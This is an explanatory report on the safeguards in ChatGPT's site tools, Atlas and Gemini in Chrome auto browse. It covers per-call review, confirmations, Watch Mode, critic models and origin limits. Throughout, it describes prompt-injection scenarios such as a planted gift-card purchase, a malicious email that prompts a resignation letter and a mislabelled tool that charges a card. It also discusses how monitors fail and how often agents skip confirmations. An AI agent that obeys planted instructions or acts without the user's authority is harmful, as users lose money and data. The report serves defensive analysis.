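OpenAI limits where tools can come from. ChatGPT doesn't support tools that only embedded content provides, so another company's review widget on a shop's page can't offer the agent its own tool, even if the shop would allow it. Each tool also works only on the page that provides it and disappears when that page closes. ChatGPT can still carry information from one tab to another.

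### What the review before each call compares

Before every site-tool call, ChatGPT reviews the tool and the information the tool would receive. OpenAI describes this review as an addition to the safeguards for ordinary browsing. The review is automated, and the user may not be aware of it.

The review is meant to prevent the agent from sharing data without authorisation and to stop actions that don't match the user's request. For example, a call that checks whether decaf is in stock doesn't need to include the user's home address. If the user asked for two bags, a reviewer that has both the request and the proposed call can notice that the call is for twenty, or that the tool's description is about deleting saved addresses.

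Reviewing each call separately helps when a website is hostile. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI treats both tool definitions and tool results as untrusted. Suppose the agent searches the catalogue and the result contains a planted instruction to buy a gift card. The review of the search can't catch that instruction because it happens before the result comes back. But to buy the gift card, the agent has to propose another call, which gets its own review against the original request for coffee.

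But the review happens before the function runs, so a mislabelled tool, such as an `update_cart` that also charges the saved card, can still pass.

OpenAI's help page doesn't identify the model that reviews tool calls, explain how much of the web page that model reads, or describe what the user sees when the review blocks a call. Search Engine Journal found no published error rates and no figures for how many calls ChatGPT had made or how many tasks it had completed.

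Judging the review would require at least two error rates, the share of harmful calls it lets through and the share of harmless calls it blocks. Even a low rate of false alarms can matter. If the review wrongly blocked one in 100 harmless calls, and its errors were independent, about one in ten tasks with ten harmless calls would have at least one false alarm. Users who keep getting false alarms have a reason to look for a way around the review.

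OpenAI has published such figures for the reviewer behind "Approve for me". Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, reported that the reviewer refused 90.3% of test actions in which a coding agent overstepped its task, but warned that it did not guarantee security. Those tests involved Codex actions outside a restricted computing environment, so the result can't be used as an error rate for site tools.

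In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Intermittent ChatGPT MCP tool calls blocked by OpenAI safety checks*, a developer describes harmless calls to a file-storage connector that ChatGPT sometimes blocked and later allowed. When a call was blocked, the developer's server received no request and logged nothing. This is one developer's report, and it concerns a tool that runs on a server rather than in a web page. If site tools behave the same way, a shop may have no record of the false alarms its customers run into.

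### Which actions wait for the user

ChatGPT asks the user for confirmation before sharing personal information, making a purchase, deleting data, changing account permissions or sending a message for them. The same requirements apply whether the agent calls a site tool or clicks a button, so a shop can't bypass confirmation by offering `place_order` as a site tool.

Two further rules determine what counts as the user's approval.

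The first rule is that instructions from a website or a site tool can't authorise a sensitive action. If `update_cart` returns the new cart along with a claim that the customer has already approved payment, that claim doesn't authorise the payment, because only the user can. The rule also applies to honest shops. A checkout tool may return a message that it needs a phone number to continue, but that message doesn't give the agent permission to hand the number over.

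The rule covers only sensitive actions and the sharing of information. A planted sentence could still lead the agent to put a more expensive coffee in the cart, and only the automated review or an attentive user could stop it.

OpenAI doesn't explain what enforces the rule, and the rule's reliability depends on that. A fixed program that blocks an order until the user presses a button would be hard for a web page to bypass. A model trained not to take permission from web pages could still make a mistake, and Google warns developers that attackers have repeatedly succeeded against agents built on the best models.

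Under the second rule, ChatGPT explains what sensitive information it will share, where it will send it and why, then asks for confirmation immediately before sending it. It does this even if the user has already approved the website or the task. If a tool requests information from outside the current page, ChatGPT also asks the user to verify that request.

Suppose the user approves the coffee shop and tells ChatGPT to send a bag to a friend. Three steps later, a gift tool requests the friend's address, phone number and date of birth. The user could hardly have agreed to that at the start, because only the shop knew what the tool would request. The new confirmation comes once the data and the recipient are known, so the user can decide that a coffee delivery doesn't need a date of birth.

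OpenAI is less specific about purchases. It promises a confirmation but doesn't commit to including the items, total or delivery address. According to the Filipino edition of OpenAI's release notes, *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the newer ChatGPT Wallet shows the merchant, items, total and card before a purchase, and the user then approves it with a face or fingerprint scan. Wallet launched on 13 November for "dots", OpenAI's always-on agents, and the announcement doesn't extend it to site tools.

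It's also unclear how ChatGPT recognises a purchase. This is easy with a tool called `place_order`, but the agent may not detect that it should ask for confirmation before using the `update_cart` tool that secretly charges a card. This is the most serious weakness in the sequence, because the same misleading description could both get past the automated review and keep the confirmation from appearing.

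OpenAI later added monitoring that might catch some of these cases. The monitoring, introduced with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, looks for signs that an agent has misread its instructions. If it finds a possible case, it can pause or stop the conversation so that the user can review what happened. OpenAI describes this as a feature of the model and does not specifically mention site tools.

### The record of tools used

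The conversation shows site-tool activity in the order it occurs. A separate view called Sources groups this activity by website and includes the tools ChatGPT used. The address-bar arrow also has a "recently used" button for the tools ChatGPT has called.

The record can show whether ChatGPT called the search tool or the order tool. It may be less useful for finding out what went wrong, because OpenAI doesn't specify whether the record includes the inputs to each call or the calls that the review blocked. If an entry for `place_order` left out the quantity and address, it wouldn't explain why an order was too large or went to an old address, and the user would have to check the shop's order page.

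Search Engine Journal noted that neither OpenAI nor Shopify had explained what merchants can see in their analytics or how they can tell which sales came through an agent. A customer who disputes an order may therefore have a better record of the agent's part in it than the merchant does.

### Two bags in the cart, then an order

Suppose the user has signed in to the coffee shop in the built-in browser and types, "Put two bags of the cheapest decaf in my cart." A minute later the user adds, "Now buy them and send them to my home address." The table follows both requests, on the assumption that "Approve for me" is off and that the shop offers the `place_order` tool from earlier. (Some shops' tools stop at the checkout page.)

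| Point in the task | What the user sees | What software does |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT wants to use the shop's website | An access prompt, if the shop is new | Applies any saved permission or block |
| The page offers its tools | A gray arrow, and the list if the user opens it | Looks for a tool that fits the request |
| ChatGPT proposes `update_cart` with two bags | No documented prompt | Reviews the tool and inputs |
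| The cart changes | A blue arrow and the new cart on the page | Treats the tool's result as untrusted |
| ChatGPT proposes `place_order` with the total and address | No documented prompt for the review itself | Reviews the tool and inputs |
| The order is ready to send | A request for confirmation | Holds the order until the user answers |
| The shop accepts the order | The shop's response on the page | Adds the call to the activity record |

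If the user has already allowed the shop, ChatGPT can change the cart without asking. Filling a cart isn't on OpenAI's list of sensitive actions, and the user can easily undo it. Relying on software here seems reasonable, particularly as the user can watch the page.

The purchase needs the user's confirmation both because it spends money and because it may give the shop a home address. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the user gets one prompt or two, or whether the automated review comes before or after the user's confirmation. Reviewing first would avoid asking the user about calls that the software would block anyway, while reviewing last would let the software check exactly what is about to go to the shop.

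The confirmation is the user's last chance to compare the order with what they meant. The automated review can catch an order for twenty items, since the user asked for two. It would have more trouble with an old address saved as "Home", because that matches the words of the request. The user would probably spot the old address at once if the prompt or the page shows it.

### What the off switch leaves on

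To turn the feature off, the user opens Browser settings in the desktop app, selects Permissions and turns off "Enable site tools". OpenAI implies, but doesn't state, that the setting is on by default. It tells users that they have nothing to install or configure, that ChatGPT discovers tools automatically, and that they can turn the setting off.

The documented switch covers site tools in general, so it also turns off tools from websites the user trusts. It doesn't affect regular browsing, so the agent could still click "Place order", though the confirmation requirement for purchases would apply.

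Turning site tools off limits the agent to the page's ordinary controls, so it can no longer call functions that the visible page doesn't have. It also removes the review of clearly stated inputs before each call, and OpenAI doesn't promise an equivalent check before each click. If the user has reason to distrust a website, it's better to refuse access altogether, because a hostile page can mislead an agent whether it clicks or calls functions.

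Other settings cut off more:

| Action | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off "Enable site tools" | Calls to site tools in the built-in browser | Clicking and typing on allowed websites |
| Block the shop in the browser settings | The agent's use of the shop in the built-in browser | Work on other websites |
| Clear the built-in browser's cookies | Use of the signed-in sessions stored there | Browsing while signed out, or after a new sign-in |
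| Disable Browser Use in the built-in browser (administrators only) | The agent's browsing there | Browsing through the Chrome extension, unless the administrator disables that too |

The last row matters most to organisations. OpenAI gives administrators separate controls for the built-in browser, the Chrome extension and the agent's use of desktop applications, but its guide describes no control for site tools alone. To keep agents out of the company's payroll website, an administrator can set a rule that blocks its origin, which overrides any other matching rule. Disabling only the built-in browser could leave the payroll website open to an agent in Chrome, where the employee may already be signed in.

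OpenAI's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, has its own settings. The user can review every request for a new website, have ChatGPT check the address and ask only if it seems unsafe, or allow every website, which OpenAI advises against. The cloud browser also keeps its own cookies, so someone who clears the cookies in the desktop app's browser may still be signed in to the same shop in the cloud browser. To end that session, the user has to clear the cloud browser's cookies under Settings > Cloud browser.

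## How ChatGPT Atlas offers signed-out browsing and Watch Mode

Atlas, a browser that OpenAI launched for macOS on 21 October 2025, let users keep its agent out of their signed-in accounts. In ChatGPT's desktop app, turning off site tools still leaves the agent with access to every account the user has signed in to there. The Atlas agent could work without the user's cookies, and on some sensitive sites it was supposed to work only while the user watched. OpenAI offered this agent mode as a preview to Plus, Pro and Business subscribers, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025).

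Atlas is no longer available. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave users about 30 days' notice that the browser would stop working on 9 August 2026 and directed them to the ChatGPT desktop app and Chrome extension. Those products replaced Atlas's browsing but not all of its controls.

### An agent without the user's cookies

In signed-in mode, the agent worked in the user's current browsing session and could use any account open there. In signed-out mode, which OpenAI calls "logged out mode", the agent didn't use any existing cookies. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, it also couldn't be signed in to an account without the user's specific approval. The user could therefore limit the agent's access without signing out of anything. A shop, for example, would have received no session identifier with the agent's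 request and would have treated the agent as a new visitor.

Suppose the user wants the cheapest decaf. The agent compares three shops while signed out and needs an account only at the cheapest shop's checkout. The user can then sign in to that shop and stay signed out of the mail service and the bank. OpenAI recommended this kind of limited sign-in in December 2025 for tasks that need an account. The user must still confirm the purchase separately.

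OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent, the July 2025 product that it later built into Atlas, help separate the harms that signed-out mode removes from those that remain. In one set of tests, a planted instruction tried to make the agent go and fetch private information and then leak it. The model resisted 67% of these attacks, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). Signed-out mode blocks such an attack if the information is behind a sign-in, because the agent can't open the mailbox. In another set, the private information was already in the conversation, and the model resisted 78% of the attacks. Signed-out mode doesn't help here. If the user has typed a home address into the request, the agent has the address whether or not it has any cookies. (Both scores are for the model alone, without OpenAI's monitors and filters, on scenarios drawn from attempts to break it.)

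In signed-out mode, a planted review can also still bias the agent's recommendation, and the agent can still submit a form that requires no account. Once the user signs in to the coffee shop's site, a hostile review there can again lead to an unwanted order.

In both modes, the agent couldn't run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or reach other applications. According to the OpenAI help page quoted in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025), it also couldn't use saved passwords or autofill data, so it couldn't sign itself in with a password the browser had stored. The pages it visited weren't added to the browsing history, so the user couldn't check there afterwards where it had been.

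Atlas had a separate "ChatGPT page visibility" switch for each website. If a user turned it off for a bank's site, ChatGPT couldn't read any page there, according to OpenAI's *Web Browsing Settings on ChatGPT Atlas*. Signed-out mode alone would still have let the agent read the bank's public pages.

### Narrow tasks on trusted sites

In a post the day after the launch, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, advised people to use signed-out mode whenever a task didn't require their accounts. He thought signed-in mode best suited "well-scoped actions on very trusted sites". He considered asking the agent to add ingredients to a shopping cart safer than telling it to review the user's emails and take whatever actions are needed. Willison (2025) reproduces the post at length in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*.

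A narrow request tends to expose the agent to fewer pages written by strangers, and it makes unrelated actions easier for automated review to spot. If the user asks for "whatever actions are needed", an action prompted by a planted instruction can look like part of the task.

But a trusted site can contain untrusted text. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) includes a demonstration in which the user asks for a draft out-of-office reply. The agent reads a malicious email in the inbox and instead sends the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. The request was narrow, and the user presumably trusted the mail service. But anyone can send an email to an inbox, so for signed-in work, who can write on a site may matter more than who runs it.

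### Watch Mode requires presence, not a decision

OpenAI has always listed Watch Mode separately from the confirmation of purchases and messages. It introduced both with Operator, a browser agent released as a research preview in January 2025. In Watch Mode, Operator paused automatically on certain websites, such as email services, when the user became inactive or left the page. The user could resume the task after returning. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) explains that Operator did this because mistakes on such sites may do more harm, for example by exposing sensitive information.

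In ChatGPT agent, signing in to an email or bank account turned Watch Mode on for the rest of the task, and the agent paused if the user left the conversation. In Atlas, according to Stuckey, the browser warned the user that the site was sensitive and required its tab to stay active. In all three products, software determined when supervision was necessary and whether the user was present, but any checking of the agent's actions was up to the user.

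A third control, takeover, let the user operate the mouse and keyboard. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, the agent asked the user to take over to enter passwords and payment details, and did not record them. ChatGPT agent also took no screenshots during a takeover. This kept the password from the agent, but the agent could still use the account because it resumed in the session the user had just opened. The cookies also persisted for later sessions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*.

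| Control | What the user has to do | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Watch Mode | Stay on the page | The agent continues while the user appears to be present |
| Confirmation | Approve or refuse an action | The agent waits |
| Takeover at the agent's request | Operate the page | The agent waits |

The last column matters most for a mistaken order. Under Watch Mode, an agent about to buy twenty bags of coffee will buy them unless the user notices and stops it, perhaps within a second or two. A confirmation pauses the order for as long as the user needs to read it. However, Watch Mode covers every step on the site, including harmful steps that the agent doesn't recognise as needing approval.

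Software can detect whether a tab is active more easily than whether the user is paying attention. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, compared Watch Mode to a driver-assistance system that requires hands on the wheel. When Willison tried Atlas on GitHub and an online banking site, Watch Mode didn't seem to start on either, and the agent kept navigating after Willison switched to another application. This was one quick test the day after launch, and a tab can stay active in its window while another application is in front. Users still had no easy way to know in advance which sites would trigger Watch Mode.

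### How often the model asked for confirmation

Before adding safeguards, OpenAI gave Operator's model 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within minutes, while the other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

- It sent an email to the wrong recipient.
- It removed email labels in bulk on two occasions.
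- It put the wrong date on a reminder to take medication.
- It ordered the wrong food.

OpenAI trained the model to ask before completing an action that affects the outside world, such as making a purchase or sending an email. In tests on 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action, the model asked for 92% of the confirmations its policy required. OpenAI also trained it to refuse some of the riskiest tasks, including bank transactions, and it did so in 94% of test cases.

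OpenAI (2025) reran the confirmation test in May 2025, when a newer model replaced the first one in Operator, and reported 94%. ChatGPT agent scored 91.0% that July. OpenAI considers this an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were false negatives, which apparently means the test marked them wrongly. OpenAI also began to report critical actions separately, with almost perfect scores.

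| Date and model | All required confirmations | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, Operator (GPT-4o) | 92% | Not reported separately | Not reported separately |
| May 2025, Operator (o3) | 94% | 100% | Not reported separately |
| July 2025, ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 98% | 99% |

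The 2026 scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because OpenAI introduced a new version of the test with GPT-5.4. OpenAI also changed how the model learns when to ask for confirmation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that the model was previously trained to follow a single fixed policy. It now receives the policy as written instructions, which OpenAI can revise without retraining the model. Either way, the model has to recognise that an action requires confirmation.

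The July 2026 figures, from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), are also relevant to site tools, because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that could use them at launch. The model scored 98% on financial transactions, which implies that it failed to ask first in about one in 50 of the test's transactions. The test covered computer use in general, so the rate for site tools may differ.

Recall also leaves out needless requests. A model that asked before every click would score 100% and be unbearable to use.

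### The arithmetic of missed requests

If the model requests a share *r* of required confirmations, and each request is independent of the others, the probability that it requests all *n* confirmations a task requires is *r*ⁿ.

Operator asks for a required confirmation 92% of the time, so the chance that it asks for all of them is about 66% (0.92⁵) in a task that requires five and about 43% in a task that requires ten. When a task requires nine or more, Operator is more likely than not to miss at least one. At GPT-5.6 Sol's 98% rate for financial transactions, the chance that all ten payments in a task prompt a confirmation request is about 82%.

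Independence is probably a poor assumption. A model that fails to recognise one calendar deletion as needing approval will probably miss the next one too. In the extreme case, where the model asks for approval either every time in a task or never, 92% of ten-step tasks would include every confirmation and 8% would include none. Either way, the model misses an average of 0.8 requests per ten, so the same recall can mean an occasional lapse for many users or no protection for a few. Prompt injection makes independence even less plausible, since the text that induces a harmful action may also lead the model to treat approval as unnecessary.

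If the model fails to ask for confirmation, this does harm only if the action is also wrong. Suppose that five tasks in 100 contain a serious error, as in OpenAI's small trial, that each error occurs at an action requiring confirmation, and that the model fails to ask 8% of the time, whether or not the action is wrong. Even if users caught every error they were asked about, about one task in 250 would still go seriously wrong. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by roughly 90%. That is close to the model's 92% recall, so the estimate seems to assume that users catch nearly every mistake they are asked about. This is optimistic, because people's attention drifts easily when they supervise.

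### Was the main defence a watchful user?

On launch day, Willison objected that the main defence against prompt injection seemed to be the user carefully watching the agent at all times. Stuckey's post the next day listed defences that don't depend on the user. OpenAI had trained the model to ignore malicious instructions, added overlapping safeguards and built systems to detect and block attacks. It could also watch for new attacks across all its users and respond quickly. Stuckey still called prompt injection an unsolved problem.

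This answered part of the objection. Willison welcomed the rapid response and called signed-out mode "very smart", but still thought that signed-in mode left security decisions to people who couldn't reasonably be expected to make them. He also argued that 99% is a failing grade in security, because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 1%. That argument is stronger against safeguards that work most of the time than against signed-out mode, because an attacker who fully controls a signed-out agent still has no session cookie for the user's bank.

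In December, OpenAI described how it had further hardened the Atlas agent. It had trained a language model to attack the agent using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures. The attacking model could test an attack in a simulator, see how the agent reasoned and acted in response, and revise the attack before committing to it. It found attacks that took the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, including some strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

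OpenAI's December account contains no attack success rates from before and after the update, so it's hard to judge how much safer Atlas became. OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" and still advised users to limit signed-in access, check confirmations carefully and give specific instructions.

Newer models are much harder to mislead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests of instructions hidden in outside content, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attacks that succeeded therefore fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions. These results weaken the claim that users are the main defence, although an attacker who can plant text on many pages gets many attempts.

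### What replaced Atlas's controls

None of the successors lets the user choose signed-out mode for each task. The built-in and cloud browsers keep sign-ins for later tasks, so the user has to clear the saved sessions to get the same effect. OpenAI's cloud browser couldn't sign in anywhere at first, according to Notebookcheck's August 2026 report on the change. Now it pauses at a supported sign-in page and shows a secure form after a separate model has checked the request for signs of phishing. The password goes directly to the remote browser, bypassing the agent's model.

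Users can still take control of the cloud browser by requesting a link, and the agent can ask for help when it gets stuck. However, in MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer sometimes couldn't take over because the interface had frozen.

OpenAI's guides to the built-in and cloud browsers do not describe a Watch Mode. The cloud browser is designed for unattended use and can keep working after the user has closed the computer or turned off the phone. It pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. Recall matters more here than it did under Watch Mode, because if the model fails to ask before a payment, there may be nobody watching to stop it.

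## How Gemini in Chrome checks actions and limits sites

OpenAI's confirmation tests measured how often the model doing a task stops to ask before making a payment. For its Chrome agent, Google added a second model that checks what the agent is about to do, and it limited which websites the agent can use. Parker described this design on 8 December 2025, about seven weeks before Google released the agent.

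Google calls the agent auto browse. It is part of Gemini in Chrome, the assistant in the browser's side panel, and it launched on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). At first, only US subscribers to Google's AI Pro and AI Ultra plans could use it, as Captain (2026), in *Chrome’s New AI Can Shop and Log In for You*, reported. It reached Android phones in the US that August, according to Sood (2026), in *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*, and subscribers in India had it by October, according to Kanchwala, in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*

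Auto browse works in the user's own Chrome, with every session the user has open there. Google still describes it as experimental.

### The critic's check, step by step

Gemini's planning model reads the user's request and the web page and chooses each action. Google trains this model on known attacks and uses a technique called spotlighting to make it favour the user's instructions over the page's. Parker still considers the planning model inherently vulnerable to prompt injection, so Google added the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that does not read the pages.

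Suppose the user asks auto browse to put two bags of the cheapest decaf in the cart.

1. The planner reads the shop's page and proposes an action, such as clicking "Add to cart".
2. Before Chrome performs the action, the critic receives the user's goal and some data about the action, but not the raw content of the page.
3. The critic judges whether the action serves the goal, and accepts or vetoes it.
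4. If the critic accepts, Chrome performs the action, unless another safeguard stops it.
5. If the critic vetoes, the action does not run. The critic sends feedback to the planner, which proposes something else, and the check starts again.
6. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

Until the last step, software does all the checking. Parker doesn't specify how many vetoes count as repeated failure. The number matters because each new proposal gives the critic another chance to accept a harmful action by mistake. If the critic wrongly accepted 5% of harmful proposals and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 14% after three harmful proposals and 40% after ten. Errors on near-identical proposals are probably not independent, which makes retries less dangerous, but the feedback tells a misled planner what to change,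 which could make them more dangerous.

### What the critic can't see

Isolating the critic keeps a planted review from influencing it, because the critic never reads the review. If the user asked for coffee and the review leads the planner to buy a gift card, the critic should veto the purchase because it doesn't match the request. The same review might also mislead a second model that read the page.

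Google based the critic partly on the dual-LLM pattern, in which one model reads untrusted text and another, which can act, never sees it. Chrome applies only part of the pattern, because its planner both reads the page and chooses the actions.

Isolating the critic limits the context it has for judging an action. Google hasn't published which data about an action the critic receives. If it receives only the fact that the agent is about to click a button on the coffee shop's site, it can't distinguish a button that opens the cart from one that charges the card. The button's label would help, but the shop wrote the label, and on a hostile site an attacker would write it. Parker says that the critic sees no "unfiltered" web content and that text from the web can't poison it "directly", which leaves room for some filtered content and for influence that passes through the planner.

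Other attacks lead to actions that fit the user's goal. If the user asks for the best decaf and a planted review praises an overpriced one, adding that coffee to the cart appears to match the request. Actions are even harder to check when the user says "do what this email asks", because the critic would need the email's contents to judge them.

Google's newer agent, which runs in a cloud browser instead of the user's Chrome, gives its reviewer more information. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes an Action Safety Agent that compares the user's request, the steps taken so far and the exact details of the proposed action. If the proposed action is only a click on "Place order", the earlier steps could show that the cart holds twenty bags. Google doesn't specify how much website text reaches this reviewer through those steps and details, so Google may have given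 up some of the critic's isolation to provide this context.

The critic is still useful because an attacker often wants something unrelated to the task, such as an email sent during a coffee order, and recognizing that mismatch takes little context. The critic is much less suited to checking that the order itself is right, so the user has to do most of that checking.

### Agent Origin Sets on a shopping trip

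A second safeguard, Agent Origin Sets, limits where the agent can go. A gating function decides which of the planner's proposed origins are relevant to each task. Like the critic, this function isn't exposed to untrusted web content. The full design has two sets: read-only origins, where the agent can read pages, and read-writable origins, where it can also click and type.

For the decaf order, a coffee review site could be read-only and the shop read-writable. The user's bank and mail service would be in neither set, even if the user is signed in to them. An advertisement from another origin embedded in the shop's page would also be in neither set, so Chrome would show it to the user but not send its text to the model.

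Suppose the planner then finds a link to a cheaper shop. Before Chrome opens the new site, a variant of the critic checks whether it is relevant to the task. If it is, Chrome adds the site and starts loading it. The same check applies if a page automatically sends the browser to a new origin, for example when the shop passes the customer to a payment company.

A web address can itself carry private information to whoever runs the site, so Chrome restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones.

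The origin sets limit how far a successful attack can spread, because the agent can send what it reads only to read-writable origins. The limit is weaker for tasks that need private data. If the user asks the agent to find an order number in their email and request a refund, the agent needs read access to the email and write access to the shop's site, and it could then send the shop more than the order number.

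Google's first version tracked only the read-writable set. That may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Gemini in Chrome read embedded frames from other origins. They also noted that Google had not explained how the gating function decides what is relevant, or how well that decision resists malicious input. In August, Berschadski wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* (2026) that Chrome limits agents to origins strictly relevant to the task, but did not specify whether Chrome now used the read-only set.

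Site limits also do little to stop the agent from reusing what it has already read. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, Gemini carried the content of a chat from one tab to another. They warn that the agent could read false contact details on a fake bank page and repeat them later, when the user asks for the bank's phone number.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative that doesn't need to judge relevance. The software labels whatever the agent reads with the origin it came from, and carries the label over to anything the agent writes from it. If the agent is about to enter labelled data on a different origin, the software detects this with a fixed comparison, stops the agent and asks the user. In BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent, this cut violations on the paper's own benchmark to zero and added between 2% and 6%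 to the running time. But it would also interrupt someone who wants to copy a recipe's ingredients into a grocery order, and users can still approve a harmful transfer by mistake.

### Fixed rules and models' judgements

Some of Chrome's safeguards are fixed rules, which give the same result whatever the planner has read. Others depend on a model's judgement.

| What Chrome checks | What decides | Result |
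|---|---|---|
| A visit to a sensitive site, such as a bank | A fixed list of sites | Chrome asks the user |
| A web address written by the model | A fixed rule | Only known, public addresses can open |
| A visit to a new origin | A model judges relevance | Chrome adds the origin or keeps the agent out |
| A proposed action | The critic, a model | The action goes ahead or back to the planner |
| Planted instructions in a page | A classifier, also a model | Chrome blocks actions based on them |
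| A purchase, message or other consequential action | Apparently a model, at least in part | The agent tries to pause for the user |

The classifier reads every page the agent sees, so it can find a planted instruction, but an attacker can also write text to get past it. The critic can't find the instruction but may detect the odd action that results.

Cyber Security 360's *Con l’architettura agentica di Chrome Enterprise il browser è un'altra cosa* classes Agent Origin Sets as deterministic and the critic as non-deterministic. But the sets are only partly deterministic. The browser can reliably keep the agent off sites outside the set, but a model decides which sites to include. If the model includes an attacker's site because it looks relevant to a coffee order, the browser will enforce a set that contains it.

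Fixed lists also miss some sites. If a small credit union's site isn't on the list of sensitive sites, visiting it won't trigger that confirmation, although the critic may still reject the visit.

### No published attack success rate

Google uses attack success rates internally to check whether engineering changes make Chrome's agent safer. It has not published an attack success rate for auto browse, or figures for how many harmful actions the critic vetoes and how many harmless ones it blocks. Anthropic has published attack success rates for its own browser agent. The most informative comparison for Chrome would be the success rate of the same attacks with the critic on and with it off.

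Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents*, published in November 2026, describes the artificial web of thousands of simulated sites that Google uses for its tests. When the agent tries to open YouTube, for example, it uses the real address, but software intercepts the request and returns a generated site. Google can plant hostile instructions in a page's text, images, accessibility labels or WebMCP tools at any step of a task.

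The tests use real addresses because a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Engineers at first selected each attack through an extra part of the page's address, but models often noticed it, according to Mediasat's *Google built an isolated internet to test Chrome’s AI agents* (2026). The engineers then moved the selection to a part of the request outside the address. Each engineer can now test more than 1,000 attack variants a day, over 30 times as many as by hand. These figures don't show how often Chrome's defences stop an attack.

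Independent evidence is limited. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked auto browse to do what a test page said, it did not follow the page's instructions. However, they tried only a simple attack and thought a more sophisticated one might work. Google pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach of the agent's security boundaries.

### When the user has to act

Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the help page for the feature, describes several points at which a person comes in:

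- Before a task begins, the user reviews Gemini's plan and clicks "Start Task".
- The user confirms visits to sites with highly sensitive financial or health data.
- The user gives permission before Google Password Manager signs in to a site for Gemini.
- The user confirms before the agent sends a message, changes the user's data, submits a web form or schedules an event.
- The user takes over to finalise a payment, accept terms of service or create an account.

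Approving the plan is the broadest of these decisions, because Gemini chooses which sites to use and may share the user's personal information with them. It is also the decision the user makes with the least information. The user can correct a misunderstanding, such as the wrong kind of coffee, but can't check the total because no shop has calculated it yet.

A takeover is stricter than a confirmation because the user presses "Place order" on the shop's own page, which would usually show the items and the total. In Parker's account, the agent could either ask for confirmation of a purchase or hand control to the user, but Google now lists the final step of a payment under takeovers.

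Google describes both safeguards cautiously, saying that Gemini "aims to" ask for confirmation and "may" ask the user to take over. Captain wrote at launch that auto browse wouldn't complete a purchase on its own, but Google's help page is the safer guide. It lists buying something without the user's permission among the mistakes auto browse could make, and holds the user responsible for unexpected purchases.

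Passwords are better protected because Password Manager signs in without giving them to Gemini, so a misled planner has no stored password to leak. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also found that Gemini did not read text typed into a masked password field, whereas Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome did. But Chrome keeps a list of sites where the user has allowed Gemini to sign in automatically, so one approval apparently covers later sign-ins.

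### The work log and the stop button

Auto browse lists each step in a work log as it goes. The user can pause the task and take over, hand it back, or end it by clicking the Stop button or closing the task's tab.

On its help page, Google calls monitoring the most important protection against risk and says Chrome's safeguards aren't intended to replace it. But Jacobs's *Google introduces agentic AI browsing to Chrome with "Auto Browse"* describes tasks that run in the background and alert the user when they finish or need permission, so the user doesn't have to watch. AI Ultra subscribers can request up to 200 tasks a day and run several at once. Nobody can follow several work logs closely at the same time, so in practice these users rely on the alerts.

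Chrome's history marks the pages that the agent visited with a special icon. But Nunzio Fiore, who runs Memori, an Italian company that builds AI agents for businesses, told Cyber Security 360 that the website's own logs show only the person, so an investigator can't tell whether the person or the agent clicked a button.

Stopping is more complicated with Gemini Spark, another Google agent that can use auto browse. Spark can work in the user's own Chrome or in a remote browser. Clicking Stop in Chrome's side panel ends Spark's browsing there, but Gemini then tries to continue another way, possibly in the remote browser or with a different tool. To cancel the whole task, the user has to click Stop in Spark's own text box. Someone who stops a purchase in Chrome because it looks wrong could easily miss this second step. The remote browser pauses when a website requires a sign-in, which would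 prevent some unwanted orders, but not at a shop where it is already signed in.

### What each setting turns off

The user can turn off auto browse by switching off "Let Gemini browse for you" under Settings > AI innovations > Gemini in Chrome. Organisations have further settings, called policies, which Google's *Gemini in Chrome* lists for administrators.

| Setting | Who controls it | What it stops | What can continue |
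|---|---|---|---|
| A site's entry under "Gemini can sign in for you" | User | Automatic sign-in to that site | Work in a session that is already open |
| "Let Gemini browse for you" | User | Auto browse in that Chrome, including for Spark | Gemini's answers about pages, and possibly Spark's remote browser |
| `GeminiActOnWebBlockedForURLs` | Organisation | Auto browse on listed sites | Auto browse on other sites |
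| `GeminiActOnWebSettings` | Organisation | Auto browse | The rest of Gemini in Chrome |
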